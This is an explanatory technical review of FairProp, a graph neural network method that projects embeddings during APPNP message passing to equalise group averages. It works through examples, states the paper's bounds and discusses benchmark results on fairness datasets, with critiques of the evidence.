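### Message passing as smoothing

FairProp modifies APPNP, a GNN from *Predict then Propagate* (2018). Most GNNs apply learned weights in every round of message passing, but APPNP separates the two steps. An ordinary neural network first turns each person's features into a short vector without looking at the links. Message passing then spreads these vectors over the graph and has no weights to learn. If H⁽⁰⁾ holds the network's output, each step computes

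H⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = (1 − γ)SH⁽ᵗ⁾ + γH⁽⁰⁾,

where S is the scaled matrix of links, with every node also linked to itself, and γ sets how much of the original vector returns at each step.

These steps gradually minimise

½γ‖H − H⁽⁰⁾‖² + ½(1 − γ) tr(Hᵀ(I − S)H).

The first term keeps each vector close to the network's output, and the second makes the vectors of linked nodes similar. If every node has d links, the second term is the sum of the squared differences across all links, divided by d + 1. The gradient of the whole expression is H − (1 − γ)SH − γH⁽⁰⁾, and subtracting it from H gives the APPNP step. The minimum is at γ(I − (1 − γ)S)⁻¹H⁽⁰⁾, but *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising* (2020) notes that inverting this matrix takes a lot of computation, so APPNP approaches the minimum step by step. FairProp takes ten steps.

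### One step on four nodes

In the school network, Carla is friends with Dina, Dina with Emil, Emil with Finn, and Finn with Carla. If we ignore the other students, each has two friends, so S replaces each student's number with the average of that number and the two friends' numbers. Suppose the neural network's outputs for the four are 10, 4, 1 and 1 respectively, and γ is 0.1, as in most of the experiments. Carla's average is (10 + 4 + 1)/3 = 5, so message passing gives her 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5.

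| Student | Network's output | Average with friends | After message passing | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 10 | 5 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Dina | 4 | 5 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| Emil | 1 | 2 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| Finn | 1 | 4 | 3.7 | 4.9 |

Message passing lowers the smoothing objective from 18.9 to 3.8, but the women now average 5.2 and the men 2.8. FairProp then adds the overall average to each person's vector and subtracts the average of that person's group:

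h_v + h̄ − h̄ₖ, for a node v in group k.

The overall average is 4, so each woman's value falls by 1.2 and each man's rises by 1.2. Both groups then average 4, and the next step starts from the values in the last column. MONET would subtract the group averages without adding the overall average back.

The projection produces the set of vectors closest to the original among those with equal group averages. It takes little computation because it requires only one average per group, and it is linear, so gradients can pass through it during training.

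### Projecting at every step or once at the end

A single projection after the last step would also make the averages equal, but it would move everyone in a group by the same amount. Projecting at every step instead leads to the embedding that minimises the smoothing objective among all embeddings with equal group averages. For two groups, Kariotakis and Konar derive the result as

X* = Y* − Q⁻¹a(aᵀY*)/(aᵀQ⁻¹a), with Q = I − (1 − γ)S.

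Y* is the result without the correction. The vector a has the entry 1/n₀ for each of the n₀ members of one group and −1/n₁ for each of the n₁ members of the other, so aᵀY* is the difference between the group averages. Multiplying by Q⁻¹ spreads the correction along the graph's links.

In the full school network, suppose the women's untreated average is 2 higher than the men's. Projecting only after the last step moves each of the eight students by 1. With γ = 0.1, projecting at every step moves Ana, Bea, Georg and Hugo by 1.12 each, and the four students with friends of both genders by 0.88 each.

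Kariotakis and Konar object that a single final projection puts most of the burden on the minority. With groups of 40 and 240, each member of the minority moves by 86% of the difference between the group averages, and each member of the majority by 14%. But projecting at every step doesn't necessarily change this. If every node has the same number of links, the corrections still add up to zero over the whole graph, so the average shift of each group stays the same and only the distribution within each group changes.

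The paper illustrates the comparison on a simulated graph of that size, where projecting at every step also reduced the spread within groups. It doesn't compare the two versions' accuracy on real data.

The paper also proves that the steps converge to the unique solution. Each step reduces the bound on the remaining distance by a factor of 1 − γ, so after ten steps with γ = 0.1 the remaining distance could still be up to 35% of the initial distance. The last projection makes the group averages equal regardless of this distance. The proof covers message passing from a fixed starting point and doesn't address how well the network that supplies the starting vectors has been trained.

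### A tolerance and a variance penalty

The relaxed version of FairProp allows the group averages to differ by up to a tolerance δ. In the four-student example, the difference before the projection is 2.4. With a tolerance of 0.4, each student moves by 1 instead of 1.2, leaving averages of 4.2 and 3.8. If the difference were already below 0.4, nobody would move.

The tolerance applies to each entry of the vector separately, so if two groups' averages differ by 0.01 in each of 64 entries, the average vectors are 0.08 apart. With more than two groups, the rule limits only how far each group's average is from the first group's, so the averages of two other groups can differ by up to twice the tolerance per entry.

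The second addition is a penalty on variance within groups, equal to λ times the sum, over groups, of the average squared distance from the group's average vector. After the projection in the example, the average squared distance is 0.09 for the women and 0.81 for the men. At each step, the penalty moves every node towards its group's average by a fraction 2λ/nₖ of the distance, where nₖ is the size of the group. Convergence is guaranteed if λ is below γ/2 times the size of the smallest group, which keeps this fraction below γ.

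When the groups are the same size, the penalty pulls every node's vector by the same fraction, so a group that is more spread out than another stays more spread out. A probe can also rescale vectors that have only shrunk. The penalty can therefore reduce the parity gap without hiding the sensitive attribute.

### The bounds on the parity gap

Let δ now be the largest distance between two groups' average vectors and Cₖ the covariance matrix of the vectors in group k, which describes their spread. W holds the weights of the final prediction layer. Kariotakis and Konar prove these upper bounds:

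| Task | Upper bound on the gap in average predictions |
|---|---|
| Node classification | (1/(2√2)) × (‖W‖δ + 2 maxₖ √tr(WCₖWᵀ)) |
| Link prediction | (R/4) × (2δ + Σₖ(2αₖ + wₖ)√tr(Cₖ)) |
| Regression | ‖W‖δ |

The link bound applies to plain dot products passed through a sigmoid, the S-shaped function that turns a score into a probability. R is the length of the longest vector, αₖ is the share of same-group pairs that come from group k, and wₖ is the share of mixed pairs that include a member of group k.

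Covariance doesn't appear in the regression bound because the prediction is Wh + b, so a group's average prediction depends only on its average h. With a sigmoid, the average also depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose every woman has a score of 2, while half the men have 0 and half have 4. Both groups average 2, but the average probability is 0.88 for women and 0.74 for men. The gap is therefore 0.14, while the two-group version of the classification bound gives 0.5.

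Link prediction has the same problem. If the two nodes of a pair are drawn independently, their average dot product is the dot product of their groups' average vectors. When the groups have equal average vectors, the average raw score is therefore the same for every pairing of groups, and the spread within groups affects the average prediction only through the sigmoid.

An earlier bound in *FairGAT* (2023) has a spread term that grows with the square root of the number of nodes, so it is not very informative for a network of 67,796 users. The new bound is never looser than this one when there are at least as many nodes as classes.

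The classification bound limits the gap in average probabilities, but the experiments measure the gap in yes-or-no predictions, which can be far larger. Suppose 90% of women score 0.1 and 10% score −0.9, while 90% of men score −0.1 and 10% score 0.9. Both groups have an average score of zero, and their average probabilities differ by only 0.003. But predicting yes for every score above zero selects 90% of the women and 10% of the men.

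### Results on node classification

Kariotakis and Konar compared FairProp with 18 fairness methods on three tasks and averaged the results over 20 runs. The version of FairProp they report makes the group averages exactly equal and has no variance penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the parity gap in points.

| Dataset and attribute | APPNP | FairProp | Most accurate rival | Rival with the smallest gap |
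|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, age | 80.9 / 3.5 | 80.8 / 0.4 | FairGP, 81.6 / 3.3 | FairSAD, 78.1 / 0.4 |
| Recidivism, race | 67.1 / 18.4 | 66.8 / 3.5 | FMP, 69.8 / 19.1 | FairGP, 68.0 / 6.4 |
| Pokec-z, gender | 67.6 / 5.2 | 67.2 / 0.7 | FairGAT, 69.4 / 2.0 | FairGAT, 69.4 / 2.0 |
| Pokec-n, gender | 67.7 / 6.6 | 67.3 / 0.2 | FairGAT, 68.6 / 2.3 | FMP, 65.3 / 1.7 |

FairProp removed at least 80% of APPNP's parity gap on every dataset and lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy. The two models differ only in the projection, so the comparison isolates its effect. On Credit, FairProp's accuracy also exceeded the 77.9% that comes from always predicting the more common label, so its small gap isn't due to giving everyone the same prediction. A parity gap of 3.5 points can remain on Recidivism because equal average scores don't ensure equal rates of positive predictions.

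The comparison with rival methods is less reliable. On Pokec-z, FairGAT was 2.2 points more accurate than FairProp, but its gap was 1.3 points larger, so neither method is better on both measures. Kariotakis and Konar used the rivals' published settings where they existed, but *FairGAT* and FairGNN's developers used region as the sensitive attribute on Pokec, and settings chosen to hide region may work poorly for gender. FairGNN's accuracy on Pokec-n was 52.8% in Kariotakis and Konar's tests, compared with 65.7% in those of Qian and colleagues, who also used region.

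Five of the 14 competing methods in this task have no Pokec results because they needed too much memory or time on an 8 GB graphics card. One is FairGP, a transformer that splits the graph into parts, although *FairGP* (2024) lists Pokec with gender as the sensitive attribute among its datasets. The comparison leaves out FMP, the method from *Fairness-aware Message Passing for Graph Neural Networks* (2023). FMP would have been a natural choice because it builds a measure of the distance between groups into message passing, and Kariotakis and Konar describe it as the only earlier method to put the sensitive attribute into that step.

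FMP is close to FairProp. *Chasing Fairness in Graphs* describes FMP as aggregating first and then debiasing. But FMP penalises differences between the groups' predicted probabilities, which makes its objective non-convex, so FairProp's convergence proof doesn't apply to it.

The Recidivism dataset covers 6,172 defendants with 7 features each, so it is not the usual Bail dataset, which has 18,876 defendants with 18 features. A GCN classifies about 84% of the Bail defendants correctly. Recidivism's number of defendants matches a widely used version of the data that the news organisation ProPublica collected on COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. If that is the source, the labels have a known flaw. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica applied a two-year cutoff to people who didn't reoffend but not to those who did, which makes the reoffending rate too high.

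### Results on links

Kariotakis and Konar tested link prediction on three citation networks. They numbered the topics, and the sensitive attribute was whether a paper's topic number was odd or even. The table gives the link AUC and the parity gap in average predicted probability.

| Network | APPNP | FairProp | EDITS | FairWire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.908 / 0.031 | 0.897 / 0.003 | 0.905 / 0.009 | 0.811 / 0.000 |
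| Citeseer | 0.885 / 0.014 | 0.875 / 0.002 | 0.879 / 0.008 | 0.817 / 0.000 |
| Pubmed | 0.957 / 0.081 | 0.942 / 0.003 | 0.966 / 0.028 | 0.917 / 0.001 |

FairProp kept more than 98% of APPNP's AUC and removed most of the gap, but other methods balanced accuracy and fairness differently. On Cora, for example, FairINV had an AUC of 0.928 and a gap of 0.027. On Citeseer, FairGP had an AUC of 0.865 and a gap of 0.001, which is hard to distinguish from FairProp's result because AUCs vary by about 0.01 between runs.

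The variance penalty could reduce FairProp's gap to zero, but only after the AUC had collapsed. When the group averages are equal and there is almost no spread, every paper has nearly the same vector.

An odd or even topic number has no social meaning, so these results can't show how much accuracy would fall if fairness were enforced between real groups. The study also doesn't report Buyl and De Bie's rank score, so same-group pairs may still rank first despite the small gaps.

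### Results on regression

The regression tasks were to predict credit scores on German and the completeness of users' profiles on Pokec. The table gives the mean absolute error and the gap between women's and men's average predictions.

| Dataset | APPNP | FairProp | EDITS | FnRGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.404 / 0.089 | 0.481 / 0.000 | 0.414 / 0.024 | 0.521 / 0.022 |
| Pokec-z | 0.199 / 0.091 | 0.200 / 0.000 | 0.587 / 0.006 | 0.249 / 0.004 |
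| Pokec-n | 0.199 / 0.152 | 0.199 / 0.000 | 0.586 / 0.020 | 0.239 / 0.020 |

The zeros follow from FairProp's design, because in regression its vector has only one entry, the prediction itself, so the last projection directly equalises the groups' average predictions. But it equalises them over everyone in the graph, and a random test set would normally still show a small difference. The reported gap therefore probably covers the whole graph, including the people used in training.

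On German, FairProp's error was 0.481, which is 19% higher than APPNP's and more than a zero gap requires. Projecting APPNP's finished predictions once would also have brought the gap to zero. This would have moved predictions by at most half of APPNP's gap on average, or 0.045, so the error could not have risen above about 0.449. On this dataset, projecting at every step seems to have done worse than the simpler correction it was meant to improve on. Allowing a tolerance lowered FairProp's error to 0.448, but the gap was then no longer zero.

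EDITS is also an attractive alternative on German, with an error close to APPNP's and a gap of 0.024, but on Pokec its error was almost three times FairProp's. Kariotakis and Konar had to adapt it from classification, so this may be weak evidence about the method itself.

FnRGNN (Park and Lim, 2025) is the only competing method designed for regression on graphs. It matches the shapes of the groups' prediction distributions as well as their averages, because groups with equal averages can still have very different distributions.

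In their own experiments, a GNN that matched only the groups' averages had a larger distance between the groups' distributions than an untreated GNN on three of four datasets. On Pokec-n, for example, the distance was 0.024, compared with 0.018 for the untreated GNN. These figures may be unreliable, because some of the distances in the study are smaller than the difference between the averages, which is impossible under the study's definition of distance. Kariotakis and Konar report only the difference between averages, so it isn't known whether FairProp also increases the distance between the distributions.

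### What the low cost shows

The classification results are good evidence that a GNN can nearly reach parity on these datasets without losing much accuracy, but weaker evidence that FairProp is the reason. When Kariotakis and Konar raised the tolerance from zero to the point where the constraint had no effect, the parity gap grew but classification accuracy hardly changed. APPNP therefore lost little accuracy by moving towards parity on these tasks, and it might lose as little with another method.

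A rough calculation for Pokec-n gives a similar answer. With groups of equal size, narrowing the gap by 6.4 points requires changing about 3.2% of all predictions. The best ones to change are those the model is least certain about. If 55% of these were correct before the change, 45% are correct afterwards, and overall accuracy falls by 0.3 points, compared with the 0.4 points FairProp lost.

Zhao and Gordon's lower bound doesn't rule out such small losses in accuracy. In the usual version of Credit, the base-rate gap is 5.6 points, well below FairProp's error rate of 19%. On Pokec, the base-rate gap between regions is about 3 points, but Kariotakis and Konar don't report the gap between genders. They also don't report the gap between races in their Recidivism data, so readers can't tell from the paper how much of APPNP's 18.4-point gap on that dataset exceeded the difference in the labels.

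For regression, the labels may explain why only German clearly lost accuracy. Park and Lim describe the distribution of the target on Pokec-n as nearly identical for women and men, while on German the distributions differ in both shape and average. If the same is true of the data used for FairProp, APPNP's gap between group averages on Pokec-n came mostly from its prediction errors, and removing it should not reduce accuracy, while part of the gap on German reflected a real difference in the labels.

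The starting accuracy on Pokec is another reason for doubt. FairProp's 67.3% on Pokec-n is no better than Qian and colleagues got from a network that ignores links, although the two studies may have split the data differently. A more accurate GNN might lose more accuracy under parity. Datasets with large base-rate gaps, such as Occupation or Wikidata, would be a harder test.

### Leakage was not measured

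Neither the main text nor the appendices report a probe trained on FairProp's embeddings. An appendix acknowledges that a classifier may recover the sensitive attribute when groups have equal averages but different spreads. In the four-student example, after the projection, both women are 0.3 away from the overall average of 4 and both men are 0.9 away, so each student's distance from the average reveals their gender.

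Like MONET, FairProp uses each person's sensitive attribute to change that person's vector, which can add leakage. It needs this attribute for everyone in the graph, including people whose labels it has yet to predict.

The risk that a later user could exploit the vector FairProp passes to the prediction step depends on the task. For classification, the vector has only two entries, one score per class, and contains little else to exploit or reuse. For link prediction, it has 64 entries. A developer would be most likely to share this longer vector, and equalising its group averages rules out only the simplest differences between groups.
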